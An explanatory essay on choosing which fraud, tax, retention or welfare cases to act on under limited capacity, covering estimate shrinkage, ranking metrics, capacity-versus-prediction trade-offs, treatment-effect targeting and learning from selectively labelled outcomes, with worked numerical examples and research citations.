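Let m and τ both be €100. An estimate of €300 with an error of €200 keeps a fifth of its distance from the mean, so it shrinks to €140. An estimate of €250 with an error of €50 keeps four fifths, so it shrinks to €220. The correction moves the second case from behind the first to well ahead of it.

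If all errors are the same size, the correction doesn't change the order of the cases, but it can change which ones exceed a minimum payoff per hour.

The corrected estimate is the average true payoff of all cases with the same estimate and error size. Choosing cases by their estimates doesn't change that average, so the chosen cases return what the team expects on average. This holds only if m, τ and σ are right. A team can estimate τ from the spread of its estimates, because their variance is τ² + σ² when the errors are independent of the true values. If the estimates have a standard deviation of €112 and the errors one of €50, the true payoffs have a standard deviation of about €100.

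The correction matters most when some estimates rest on far less data than others. *Decision System Engineering* reports that six of Pennsylvania's 50 top-scoring schools were among the smallest 3%, four times as many as one would expect. A few unusually strong or weak pupils can shift a small school's average a lot. A tax office that ranks industries by their past audit results would similarly find industries with a handful of audits at both ends of its list. Zadrozny and Elkan correct for the same problem when they add 200 imaginary people to each group of potential donors.

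A team can also directly measure what its chosen cases are really worth. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the bias disappears if the outcomes used to evaluate a selection were not used to make it. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) provides a way to calculate valid margins of error for the top k candidates when the same data must be used for both selection and evaluation.

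### When a few sums are very large

The formula above assumes normal distributions, which fit fraud losses and unpaid tax poorly. Suppose a tax office estimates that a company owes €2 million, when the typical sum is €20,000. If true debts sometimes reach millions and the estimates are rarely far off, the office should expect the company to owe most of the €2 million. But if large errors are more common than large debts, perhaps because of misplaced decimal points, the estimate is probably a mistake. The best guide to how much to correct an extreme estimate is what similar estimates turned out to be worth in the past.

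Large payments can also be misranked when the amount is known and only the probability is uncertain. Suppose 100 payments of €9,000 each have a 1% chance of fraud, like case E, and the model scores 90 of them at 0.5% and the other ten at 5.5%. The average score is 1%, so the model looks well calibrated for the group. But the ten overestimated payments appear to be worth €485 each, which puts them ahead of D at €290, although their true expected payoff is €80 each.

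A team that ranks cases by expected payoff should therefore check calibration among its top-ranked cases by comparing their total predicted payoff with what the investigations brought in. This takes a lot of data. With a hundred cases like C, the standard deviation is about 30% of the expected total, so a 30% shortfall could easily be bad luck. With 2,500, the standard deviation is about 6%.

### Judging a model by the cases it selects

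The area under the curve (AUC), a standard measure of ranking quality, is the probability that a model scores a random fraud above a random genuine case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are frauds and the team can check 100 cases. One model puts 50 frauds in the first 50 places and scatters the rest at random over the remaining places. Its AUC is 0.75, and the team finds 50 frauds. Another model scatters all 100 frauds at random over the first 2,000 places. Its AUC is 0.90, but the team finds only about five frauds. The second model has the higher AUC because it is better at identifying genuine cases.

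Measures of probability forecasts have a similar weakness. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (Shahroudi, Komisarenko and Kull, 2025) shows that even scores designed to reward honest probabilities can rank the less useful of two imperfect models higher for a given decision. The paper proposes learning a score that gives more weight to the outcomes that matter to the decision.

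*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) found a reversal of this kind in language models' forecasts, including those for 35 US measles seasons before the vaccine. More capable models scored better at one conventional threshold but worse when the score also covered extreme outcomes.

A fraud team can avoid these problems by testing models on later cases. For each model, the team adds up the payoffs of the cases the model would have selected, given how many the team can actually investigate. This requires knowing the outcomes of the selected cases, including any that nobody investigated at the time.

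### How accurate the estimates need to be

Casacuberta and Hardt (2026) show in *Good Allocations from Bad Estimates* that rough estimates are often enough to decide which groups to treat. They consider a planner who can treat only some groups, such as schools, and wants to treat those that would benefit most. Each group's benefit lies between 0 and 1. If every estimate is within ρ of the truth, the planner can only make mistakes about groups whose benefits are close to the cut-off for treatment. When benefits are spread fairly evenly, the share of such groups and the loss from each mistake are both roughly proportional to ρ. The total loss therefore grows with ρ², and errors of 0.1 lose on the order of 1% of the total benefit.

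The planner therefore needs far less data to limit the loss to 1%, on the order of 100 observations per group, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 to estimate each benefit to within 0.01. Casacuberta and Hardt tested this on data from five randomised trials in education, economic development, employment and health. They found nearly optimal allocations with even fewer observations than the theory suggests.

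The result doesn't carry over directly to fraud or tax investigations, because it assumes that all groups cost the same to treat and that no single group is worth a large part of the total. In the six-case example, C alone accounts for 43% of the total expected payoff, so an error that drops C from the list is expensive.

### A better model or more staff

If moderate errors cost little, an organisation may gain more from extra staff than from a better model. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, compares the two for a programme that can treat a share α of the population. The benefit of treatment is normally distributed across people, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The programme's model explains a share R² of the variance in benefits, and γ is the square root of R². If the programme treats the people with the highest predictions, the average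 gain per member of the population is

V = αμ + γsφ(z).

Here z is the value that a share α of a standard normal distribution exceeds, and φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. The first term is what the programme would achieve by choosing people at random, and the second is what prediction adds.

A small increase in α adds μ + γsz per unit, which is the expected benefit of the next person on the list. A small increase in γ adds sφ(z) per unit. Perdomo calls the first gain divided by the second the prediction-access ratio. When μ is small compared with s and α is small, the ratio is about γ/α. The exact ratio is about 39 if μ is zero, the programme treats 1% of people and the model explains 20% of the variance. Perdomo concludes that when resources are very scarce, expanding access brings far larger gains than improving prediction.

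However, this ratio compares changes of very different sizes. For a programme that treats 1% of people, one more percentage point means doubling its size, whereas adding 0.01 to γ improves the model's contribution by only about 2%. Equal percentage increases in capacity and γ have nearly equal effects. Ten per cent more capacity raises the total benefit by almost 9%, and a 10% increase in γ, which takes R² from 20% to about 24%, raises it by 10%. Perdomo does say that the ratio has to be weighed against costs. With a ratio of 39, adding capacity is the better investment only if a percentage point of capacity costs less than 39 times as much as 0.01 of γ.

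The model also assumes that many people benefit from treatment, that the agency knows the costs, and that it has enough data to use its existing features perfectly, so it can improve prediction only by collecting new ones. The results also depend on the normal distribution, under which treating the last person in the example is worth 87% of the average for everyone treated. Fraud losses are much more unequal. If predicted payoffs followed a Pareto distribution, a common model for very unequal sums, with an exponent of 1.5, the last case would be worth a third of the average, and 10% more staff would add about 3% to the total payoff. A team can see where it stands by comparing the predicted payoff of the next case it would take with the average for the cases it already checks.

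Perdomo also studies yes-or-no benefits, such as whether a pupil graduates, and finds an even stronger case for expanding capacity. Here, the programme should expand until it can treat about as many people as would benefit, and then improve its predictions.

### Finding the people in greatest need

Some agencies want to find as many people in serious need as they can, rather than maximise total benefit. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studies an agency that can screen a share α of the population and wants to find the worst-off share β. The paper measures success by the proportion of this group that the agency screens, and again assumes normal distributions.

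They describe prediction as a "first and last-mile effort" because small improvements to the model are most valuable when it explains almost nothing, or when it is nearly perfect and the share of people the agency can screen (α) equals the share it is looking for (β). In between, adding capacity usually helps more. If R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and α is no greater than β, raising α by one percentage point finds at least as many of the people the agency is looking for as raising R² by one percentage point.

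Researchers compared the benefits of screening more people and improving predictions, using German records of 274,515 jobseekers and a model that predicted how long each would stay unemployed. The model had an R² of 0.15 on people who lost their jobs in 2015. About 15% of cases were long-term, meaning more than a year without work. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted unemployment found 28% of these long-term cases, and screening 25% found 56%. Finding three quarters of them would require screening about 40% of jobseekers. Increasing the share screened by ten percentage points generally helped more than raising R² by 0.1, unless the agency was already screening a large share.

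They also tried a decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper. Using it instead of the full model reduced the success measure by only 1% to 8%, so an agency could use the simple tree and spend the savings on screening more people. The study didn't measure whether screening helped anyone find a job, and it gave no cost figures for either option.

*On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of a normal distribution and computes the value of each option from an organisation's own data. One example is a hypothetical cash-transfer programme based on a survey of 4,694 Ethiopian households. Surveying a household costs $13 and a transfer costs $100. A typical programme might have data on 20% of households and pay 5%. If the goal is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a small increase in capacity helps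 far more than a small increase in data, but it also costs about eight times as much. The larger benefit and the higher cost cancel out, so the programme's existing balance between data and capacity is already right.

If the goal gives more weight to the very poorest, the programme should spend more on surveys and less on transfers, and a new programme should put much of its initial budget into data. Similarly, a fraud team should decide whether to measure success by the number of frauds or the amount of money before it compares a new model with a new investigator.

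An organisation can also pay to verify doubtful cases before committing its main resource. *The Limits of AI-Driven Allocation* (2026) studies a planner who helps people above an upper risk level without verification, and verifies those between that level and a lower one, helping only those whose need is confirmed. With levels of 20% and 60%, verifying 100 more people lets the programme reach about 13 more people in need with the same number of places. This gain shrinks as the planner verifies more people, whatever the distribution of risk.

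### When group averages are enough

An agency may not need individual predictions. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares two ways of distributing help. An agency can pay for individual predictions and treat the worst-off people, or it can pick the worst-off schools or neighbourhoods and leave the details to local staff.

In their simplest case, treating everyone in the chosen units is at least as good as perfect individual prediction if prediction costs more than this share of the budget:

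ρ̄ × [1 − g(1 − B/C)].

Here ρ̄ is the average share of people who are too well off to benefit fully, g measures inequality between units on a scale from 0 to 1, and B/C is the budget as a share of the cost of treating everyone. Suppose ρ̄ is 30% and the budget covers 10% of people. With no inequality between units (g = 0), the agency should certainly give up prediction if it takes more than 30% of the budget. This limit falls to 16.5% at g = 0.5 and to 3% at g = 1.

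Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with household incomes in US school districts. They assume that prediction takes 20% of the budget and that local staff can avoid the best-off 30% of pupils almost without error and at no cost. Choosing whole districts worked better in greater Los Angeles and in New York State, while individual prediction worked better in Utah, where districts are more alike.

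Mashiat, Fowler and Das (2025), in *Who Pays the RENT?*, object that this assumption implicitly relies on individual targeting, and add that the cost of reaching people depends on where they live. They studied door-to-door visits to prevent evictions in and around St. Louis, using records for 26,770 residential properties. With a budget that would cover every property in three neighbourhoods of St. Louis County, visiting only high-risk properties would prevent an expected 67 evictions, compared with 12 for visiting everyone. St. Louis is highly segregated, but even its riskiest neighbourhoods contain many properties where an eviction is unlikely.

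These figures assume that a visit reduces the risk of eviction by 30%, which the study did not test. Their ratio would be the same for any other percentage that applied to every property. The budget leaves out the cost of producing the risk scores, which is central to the argument of Shirali and colleagues. This cost is close to zero for a bank that already scores every payment, but for an agency that would have to survey every household, it could determine whether the scores are worth producing.

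Waiting for better data also has a downside. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali et al., 2025) uses a later model to show that predictions for individuals can become more accurate over time while their ranking gets worse. High inequality makes this more likely and, like a large budget, can favour acting early.

### One more case or a better prediction

The six-case example shows how the choice depends on the model a team starts with. Suppose all cases take equally long and the team can check two a day. Its model produces the squared probabilities described earlier, so the team checks B and D.

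| Change | Cases checked | True expected payoff | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | B, D | €480 | – |
| One more case a day | A, B, D | €550 | €70 |
| Correct probabilities | C, D | €780 | €300 |
| Both | B, C, D | €970 | €490 |

Correcting the probabilities is worth more than four times as much as the extra capacity. It also makes the extra capacity more valuable, because the third case is then worth €190 instead of €70.

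Once the probabilities are correct, further improvements are worth much less. Suppose a new feature divides cases like C into two equally common types, one with an 18% chance of fraud and an expected payoff of €890, the other with a 2% chance and an expected payoff of €90. The team would still check the first type, but would check B instead of the second and gain €100. The second type comes up half the time, so the feature is worth €50 a day, compared with €190 for checking one more case. Even knowing for certain whether C is a fraud would be worth only €180, because 90% of the time the team would avoid losing €10 on C and gain €190 from B instead.

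Perfect knowledge of all six cases would raise the expected payoff of a team that can check two cases a day from €780 to about €1,141. Checking all six cases without that knowledge yields €1,140, so a perfect model would be worth about as much as the capacity to check four more cases a day.

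## Payoffs that depend on what the intervention changes

In the six-case example, a forecast of fraud is also a forecast of payoff, because a check stops any fraud it finds. But even a perfect forecast of which customers are about to leave is not enough to decide whom to call, because some customers will leave despite a call and others would stay without one. Likewise, a patient who would recover anyway gains nothing from a nurse's visit, and inspecting the most dangerous workplace may not produce the largest improvement.

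The treatment effect of an action is the difference between a person's outcome with the action, Y(1), and the outcome without it, Y(0). A team can't know this difference for one person in advance, so it uses the average among people with the same features x:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x].

Risk depends only on Y(0), the outcome if nobody acts. The table shows four invented customers. The effect is the number of percentage points by which a call lowers a customer's chance of leaving.

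| Customer | Chance of leaving without a call | Chance of leaving with a call | Effect | Place by risk | Place by effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 94% | 1 | 1st | 3rd |
| 2 | 70% | 73% | −3 | 2nd | 4th |
| 3 | 40% | 25% | 15 | 3rd | 1st |
| 4 | 20% | 12% | 8 | 4th | 2nd |

A team that can make two calls and ranks customers by risk will call customers 1 and 2. If a retained customer is worth €1,000 and a call costs €10, the team loses €40 on average, because a call reminds people like customer 2 to cancel. A team that ranks by effect calls customers 3 and 4 and gains €210. Risk limits how large the effect can be, since no call can lower a 3% risk by more than three percentage points, but a high risk doesn't imply a large effect.

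### When fraud fits the simpler model

If a check stops the whole loss and nothing else would have stopped any of it, the effect of checking a payment is pA, the probability of fraud times the amount. The expected payoff is then pA − c, the formula used for the six cases. More generally, if a share q₁ of the loss is saved with a check and a share q₀ without one, the expected payoff is

pA(q₁ − q₀) − c.

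When q₁ − q₀ is the same for every case, sorting by pA still gives the right order for cases that take equally long, although fewer of them are worth the €10 a check costs. The order can change when the difference varies between cases. Suppose the receiving bank would freeze 90% of the money in frauds like C without a check, and the money in D has already left, so a check recovers only 9% of it. The expected payoff of C drops from €490 to €40, and that of D from €290 to €17. A team that can check two cases should now choose B and E.

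Even an accurate fraud model doesn't show what a check changes, because it is trained to predict which payments are fraudulent. *Operational Decision-Making with Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (Vanderschueren, 2024) makes the general point that standard models find correlations, so decisions based on their predictions aren't guaranteed to work.

### Effect per unit of cost

If everyone costs the same to treat, the best rule is top-k selection, ranking people by expected treatment effect instead of expected payoff. *PAC-Bayesian Treatment Allocation Under Budget Constraints* (2022) credits this result to Bhattacharya and Dupas (2012). A planner who can treat 10% of people should treat those whose expected effect is in the top tenth, excluding anyone the treatment would harm.

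*Treatment Allocation under Uncertain Costs* (Kalashnov, Munro and colleagues, 2021) shows that if costs differ, the planner should rank people by expected effect divided by expected extra cost. In the paper's example, intensive care raises one type of patient's chance of survival by ten percentage points but takes 20 days. For a second type, it raises the chance by five points and takes five days. A hospital with 100 beds can treat five patients a day if it admits only the first type, which saves 0.5 lives a day. If it admits only the second type, it can treat 20 a day and save one life.

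This is the payoff-per-hour rule again. The rule can fail when there are only a few indivisible cases, but here each person uses a tiny part of the budget, and the planner can draw lots among people with equal ratios at the cut-off. A larger budget therefore adds people to the list without removing anyone, so an organisation can extend a campaign that has already started.

The planner has to average the effect and the length of stay separately, then divide. Suppose a third type of patient also gains five points, but half of them stay one day and half stay 19, and nobody can tell which in advance. Their average stay is ten days, so the ratio is 0.5 points a day, half the ratio for patients who always stay five days. Averaging the individual ratios (5 points a day and about 0.26) would give 2.6 and wrongly rank this type first.

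A planner can also set a price on the resource, like the price of an hour in the six-case example. In simulations by Kalashnov and colleagues, a method of this kind performed about as well as ranking by the ratio, but it met the budget only on average and often overspent. A planner who works down a ranked list can stop when the money runs out, if costs become known soon after treatment.

They also tested the ratio rule on data from Oregon, which held a lottery in 2008 for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. The benefit was the share of people who reported good health, and one measure of cost was the number of prescribed medicines. They trained the rules on half of 18,062 people and evaluated them on the other half. With a budget of one medicine per person on average, giving places at random would raise the share in good health by 2.3 percentage points. Ranking people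 by effect alone would raise it by 3.1 points, and their preferred version of the ratio rule would raise it by 3.6.

These improvements over random choice have standard errors of about half a point, so there is good evidence that the ratio rule beats random choice, but weaker evidence that it beats ranking by effect alone. In the paper's simulations, ignoring costs did no harm when they were unpredictable, but did badly when people's features predicted them.

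### Estimating effects from an experiment

Nobody observes the same person's outcome both with and without a call, so a model can't learn the call's effect the way it learns to detect fraud from labelled payments. But if calls are randomly assigned, the customers who get one and those who don't are alike on average, so the difference in their average outcomes estimates the effect. To estimate τ(x), an analyst makes the same comparison among people with similar features.

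One way to estimate the effect of an intervention is to fit one model to the treated people and another to the untreated, then subtract the untreated prediction from the treated one. Another is to transform the outcomes so that their average equals the effect. If a coin toss decides who gets a call, the analyst gives each customer who stays a score of +2 if they were called and −2 if they weren't, and gives each customer who leaves a score of 0. For customers like number 3, 75% stay with a call and 60% without, so the average score is ½ × 0.75 × 2 − ½ × 0.60 × 2 = 0.15, which is the effect of the call. The analyst can then train any ordinary prediction method on these scores.

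A causal forest adapts the random forest to estimate how an intervention's effect varies between people. Each of its trees divides people into groups whose estimated effects differ as much as possible. To estimate the effect for a new person, the forest compares treated and untreated people who often end up in the same group as that person.

All these methods need a lot of data. If 40% of a group of 1,000 students renew their financial aid on time, the standard error of that rate is about 1.5 percentage points. If half of them get a reminder, the standard error of the reminder's effect is about 3.1 points. Effects also tend to differ less between groups than risks do. With 1,000 students in each of two groups, an experiment would rank true effects of five and ten points in the wrong order about one time in eight, but would almost never rank a 20% risk above a 60% risk.

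### Judging a ranking by its effects

Marketing researchers call the effect of a campaign its uplift. To judge a ranking, they draw an uplift curve or Qini curve, which shows, for every k, the total effect of treating the top k people in the ranking. The analyst needs experimental data on people who weren't in the model's training data. To find the height of the curve at 1,000 people, the analyst takes the 1,000 with the highest scores, subtracts the average outcome of the untreated from that of the treated, and multiplies by 1,000. If costs differ, the horizontal axis shows money spent instead of people treated.

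Suppose each of the four invented customers stands for 100 similar ones. The table shows how many customers the company would keep on average.

| Calls | Ranked by risk | Random order | Ranked by effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5.25 | 15 |
| 200 | −2 | 10.5 | 23 |
| 300 | 13 | 15.75 | 24 |
| 400 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Every ranking's curve ends at the same point because by then the company has called everyone. The best curve peaks at 300 calls because calling customers like number 2 makes some of them leave.

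The area under each curve summarizes it in one number. The columns add up to 33 for ranking by risk, 52.5 for random order and 83 for ranking by effect. If a random order scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, ranking by risk scores −0.64.

If τᵢ is the effect on the person in place i of a list of n, the area under the curve is the sum of (n − i + 1)τᵢ. Divided by n, this is the expected payoff of an ordered list when capacity is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n. The area is therefore a suitable measure for a company with no idea of its budget. If a team knows it can call 1% of customers, the height of the curve at 1% is more relevant.

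### Training a model to rank effects

The area under the Qini curve has the same form as the list payoffs in the earlier work on uncertain capacity, so the same kind of ranking method can maximise it. Vanderschueren, Verbeke and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Metalearners for Ranking Treatment Effects* with six general methods for estimating effects, including the two-model and transformed-outcome methods. They trained each method in three ways: to minimise squared error, to put pairs of people in the right order, or to maximise the area using LambdaMART's way of weighting pairs. To save time, they compared each person with one randomly chosen partner per round instead of with everyone, and found little benefit from using more partners.

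Their five data sets came from simulated shoppers, an advertising experiment, two email campaigns and a promotion at an online travel agency. Of the 30 combinations of recipe and data set, training for the area did best in 16, and the other two ways of training did best in seven each. Training for the area beat squared error in 20. A fair coin would give at least 20 heads in 30 tosses about 5% of the time, and the comparisons aren't independent, so the advantage is far from certain. Squared error did relatively well on the travel agency's data. The choice of recipe mattered at least as much as the way of training it.

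On the simulated data, where Vanderschueren and colleagues knew the true effects, a model's squared error poorly predicted how well it ranked people. The ranking models had far larger errors because their scores only put people in order.

### Retention campaigns

In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) tested the usual practice of targeting the customers most likely to leave, using two field experiments described in the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for Retention Futility*. A membership organisation in North America added a gift to its renewal letter, and a mobile phone company in the Middle East offered extra credit to customers who topped up their accounts. In both experiments, the customers who got the offer were chosen at random. Ascarza then used random forests to estimate how the offer's effect varied with customers' past behaviour.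 Targeting customers by this estimated effect lowered the share who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than targeting them by risk. In some instances, targeting the riskiest customers increased the share who left.

In *Research* (2021), a Harvard Business Review article for managers, Ascarza adds that the experiments covered over 14,000 customers and that few of the most responsive were among the riskiest. At the phone company, the time since a customer's last activity predicted risk but not the response to the offer, while data use predicted the response. The article also describes an arts organisation whose gift to members seemed to have no effect on average. The gift made recent visitors more likely to renew and long-absent members less likely, perhaps because it reminded the absent members how little they used their membership.

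These gains are estimates, calculated from the experiments, of what the companies would have achieved by targeting differently. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* describes a method that also accounts for the money at stake. It ranks customers by the extra profit from an offer after its cost, and gives prediction errors more weight in training when the expected profit is larger. In two field experiments, the method led to significantly more profitable campaigns than competing models did.

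### Reminders for student aid

*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) studied reminders to community college students in New York, who must renew their federal financial aid applications every year. The control group got the colleges' usual emails, and the treatment group also got a series of texts and emails urging them to apply and offering help. In 2017, the experiment covered 25,167 students, half of them in the treatment group, and the reminders raised the share who applied by the deadline from 37% to 43%. In 2018, with 40,638 students, the reminders raised the share from 38% to 50%.

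They then used the 2017 data to estimate what the college system would have gained by reminding only half of the students.

| Students who get a reminder | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| The half least likely to apply without one | Less than a third |
| A random half | 50% |
| The half with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% |
| The half with the largest effects according to a simpler model | 75% |

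Texting the students who seemed to need help most worked worse than choosing students at random, while texting those most likely to apply anyway worked well. A text message seems to help students already close to applying more than those with little intention of applying, including many who had dropped out.

The simpler model first predicts each student's chance of applying without a reminder. It then assumes that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of applying by the same factor, which it estimates from the experiment. If that factor raises a 50% chance to 57%, it raises a 10% chance only to about 13% and a 90% chance only to about 92%. The model therefore ranks students with chances near 50% first. It has to estimate only one number for the effect of reminders, whereas the causal forest has to estimate how the effect varies with every feature.

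The forest also exaggerated how much the effects differed between students. When it predicted a ten-point difference between two groups' effects, the actual difference averaged about 5.5 to 8 points, depending on the year and the data used. This is a form of the optimizer's curse, and an organisation that compares predicted effects with costs needs to correct for it.

### Cash for the poorest or for those who gain most

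In an anti-poverty programme, a planner may want to favour the poorest people even if others would gain more. Suppose a cash transfer would eventually raise a very poor household's income by €200 a year, but would raise a slightly better-off household's income by €500 because it can invest the money. The planner should choose the poorer household only if an extra euro is worth more than 2.5 times as much to that household as to the other.

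In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) examined this trade-off in a charity's cash transfer programme in Kenya, using machine learning to predict both how deprived a household was and how much it would gain. They found that targeting by deprivation alone was unattractive under standard measures of social welfare unless the planner's preferences were extremely redistributive. This conclusion is weaker than that of the retention studies because it depends on how much weight the planner gives to the poor.

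### When ranking by risk can win

The main argument for ranking by risk is that an organisation can predict risk from its ordinary records, but needs an experiment to estimate effects, and even then the estimates may be very noisy. In Perdomo's formula, the gain from targeting is proportional to the correlation between the score and the true benefit, so a precise measure of risk can do better than a noisy estimate of the effect.

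Suppose effects have a standard deviation of three percentage points across people, and their correlation with risk is 0.5. If the estimated effects have independent errors with a standard deviation of six points, their correlation with the true effects is 3/√(3² + 6²), or about 0.45, so ranking by risk is slightly better. With four times as much data, the standard deviation of the errors falls to about three points and the correlation rises to 0.71, so ranking by estimated effect is clearly better.

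This argument works only if people at higher risk gain more. For the student reminders, those at higher risk gained less, so more precise predictions of risk would have made the targeting worse. An organisation that has never run an experiment doesn't know whether its high-risk people respond better or worse than others. Even a small experiment can help, because finding this out takes far less data than estimating an effect for every combination of features.

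Athey and colleagues used simulations based on their data to test how sample size affects the choice between a causal forest and a simpler model. The simpler model ranks students by risk alone, but it uses the experiment to decide which levels of risk to put first. With 22,192 students, the simpler model did best when effects varied little, and the causal forest did best when they varied a lot. With half as many students, the forest did best only when the variation was very large. A hybrid of the two models came close to the better one in most of the simulations with the full sample, which makes it a reasonable choice for an organisation that doesn't know how much effects vary.

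However, a simple model isn't always safe. In a 2022 working paper, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues report that planners in Kenya could have reached different conclusions about whom to target with simpler prediction models.

A company that runs campaigns regularly can also get more data by pooling them. Ebbes, Ascarza and Netzer (2026) propose a model for repeated randomised campaigns that separates the effects of campaign design, timing and each customer's responsiveness. The company can then use what it learns about a customer from one campaign to improve its targeting in the next. Ebbes et al. also ask whether frequent contact makes customers less responsive. If it does, effects measured in early campaigns would overstate the payoff of later ones.

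## Learning when only investigated cases have outcomes

A fraud team usually learns the truth only about the cases it investigates, whereas a company that runs a retention campaign learns whether each customer stayed, including those it never called. If nobody investigates a case, the records show no fraud, even though the case may be fraudulent. Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, described this difficulty for machine learning, where recorded outcomes are called labels. Medical researchers already knew a version of it as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). Verification bias arises when doctors select only some patients for the definitive test for a disease.

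Card fraud is a partial exception, since cardholders often complain about payments that nobody investigated. But *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that blocking suspicious payments hides this information, because cardholders don't complain about payments that never went through.

Counting unchecked cases as honest can badly distort a model. If a tax office audits 100 of 1,000 similar returns at random and finds 20 frauds, treating the other 900 as honest puts the fraud rate at 2% instead of about 20%. Leaving out the unchecked cases solves this only if the office chose the audits without using information missing from its data. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that selecting cases using such information distorts both training and evaluation. For example, an inspector may visit shops that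 look busy but report low sales. If 40% of the shops she visits underreport, a model trained on her visits will predict 40% for every shop with a similar return, even if the rate among the similar shops she doesn't visit is 5%.

A model can have high measured accuracy even when its labels are unreliable. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with company data, GPT-6 Astra had to find couriers who were stealing orders. It built a model from the company's history, as its instructions recommended, and counted past couriers as thieves if the risk engine had deactivated them or the fraud desk had confirmed a theft. The model had an AUC of 0.932 against these labels, but the history was reliable evidence only of theft, not of honesty. The AUC therefore reflects agreement with past decisions more than success at finding thieves.

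### How an error can last

The problem gets worse when a team uses a model to pick cases and then trains the next model on the outcomes of those cases. For example, suppose an insurer can check 100 claims a day at €10 each and receives plenty of claims of two types, all for €1,000. Type 1 claims are fraudulent 10% of the time, so checking one is worth €90 on average after the cost of the check. Type 2 claims are fraudulent 20% of the time, which makes checking one worth €190.

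The insurer has found 100 frauds among 1,000 type 1 claims. It has checked only ten type 2 claims and found no fraud, which happens by chance 11% of the time. Its model now predicts no fraud among type 2 claims, so it checks only type 1 and earns €9,000 a day instead of €19,000. With no new outcomes for type 2, the estimate never changes. Blending the estimate with an average, by adding 20 imaginary claims with a 10% fraud rate, raises it only to 6.7%, still below the 10% for type 1.

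The insurer's figures look accurate because it expects to find fraud in 10% of the claims it checks, and it does. The insurer tends to correct overestimates, because it checks those claims and finds less fraud than it expected, but underestimates can last indefinitely because it may never check the claims they apply to.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that one round of retraining on observed cases can move a model as far as its settings allow from the model that complete data would give. This can happen even if nobody's behaviour changes. The paper's example uses a very simple model in which raising the score of one type of person lowers the score of the other. If the training data includes outcomes for only 10% of people, all of one type, retraining pushes their scores to the limit without accounting for the other 90%.

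### Checking some cases at random

The simplest remedy is to pick a few cases at random. If the insurer picks five of its 100 daily checks this way and the two types are equally common, it checks about 2.5 type 2 claims a day. On average, its estimate for type 2 reaches 10% after ten more type 2 checks, or about four days, and the insurer then starts to switch.

The random checks are a cheap safeguard. If only 2% of type 2 claims were fraudulent, checking one would be worth €10 instead of €90, and the random checks would cost €200 a day, about 2% of the payoff. They don't depend on the model being right, and they may also deter fraud. However, the insurer keeps paying for them after it has learned what it needs, and it learns little from them when fraud is rare. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, five random checks a day find one fraud every 100 days on average.

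A team can instead draw cases at random, giving suspicious ones a higher chance of selection. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2025) compared two ways of choosing insurance claims in a simulation. One always checked the claim with the highest predicted probability of fraud, while the other drew claims at random in proportion to that probability. Each claim had two features between 0 and 1, and both had a true weight of 1 in the formula for fraud.

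In 50 runs of 1,000 investigations each, the first method always chose claims with both features at 1. Outcomes from these claims determine only the sum of the two weights, so weights of 1.5 and 0.5 fit the data as well as the true weights. With those weights, the insurer would predict fraud in 82% of claims with only the first feature and 62% of claims with only the second, when the true figure for both is 73%. Drawing claims in proportion to their predicted probability of fraud led to the correct weights.

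Drawing cases at random can cost a lot. In the six-case example, a team that can check one case earns €490 by choosing C. It earns €130 on average if each case's chance of being drawn is proportional to its probability of fraud, and €326 if that chance is proportional to its expected payoff. A team would probably want to use such draws for only part of its capacity.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

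When some cases are more likely to be selected than others, the average result of the checks doesn't represent all cases. The standard correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, divides each result by the case's probability of selection:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / pᵢ, summed over the checked cases.

Here yᵢ is the amount found in case i and pᵢ is the chance that the team selects it. A case with a one-in-30 chance counts 30 times when the team selects it and not at all otherwise, so on average it counts once.

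Suppose an office audits all 100 of its most suspicious returns and a random 30 of the other 900. It finds €50,000 in the first group and €3,000 in the second. Each audit in the second group represents 30 returns, so the estimated total is €50,000 + 30 × €3,000 = €140,000. Multiplying the average of all 130 audits by 1,000 would give about €408,000. Weighting removes this bias but makes the estimate less stable, since finding another €9,000 in the second group would raise it by €270,000. A team can use the same weights when it trains a model.

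Weighting cannot correct for a type of case that the team never selects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) notes that methods of this kind assume every case has some chance of selection, which is rarely reasonable when people always agree to leave certain cases alone. The selection probabilities must also be right, and calculating them from recorded features gives the wrong weights if an inspector also used unrecorded information. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that such data may give only a range for how well a selection rule would perform.

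Without random checks, a team can sometimes learn from differences between investigators, as in the contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues. Suppose an office assigns files to two inspectors at random, and one checks 30% of hers while the other checks 10%. A model can rank the files that the first inspector checked, and the office can count the frauds in the top third. Those files make up 10% of all her files, so the office can compare the model's result with the second inspector's. The comparison doesn't cover files that the first inspector didn't check. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes newer methods by Ben-Michael and co-authors that improve on existing rules of thumb for such evaluations.

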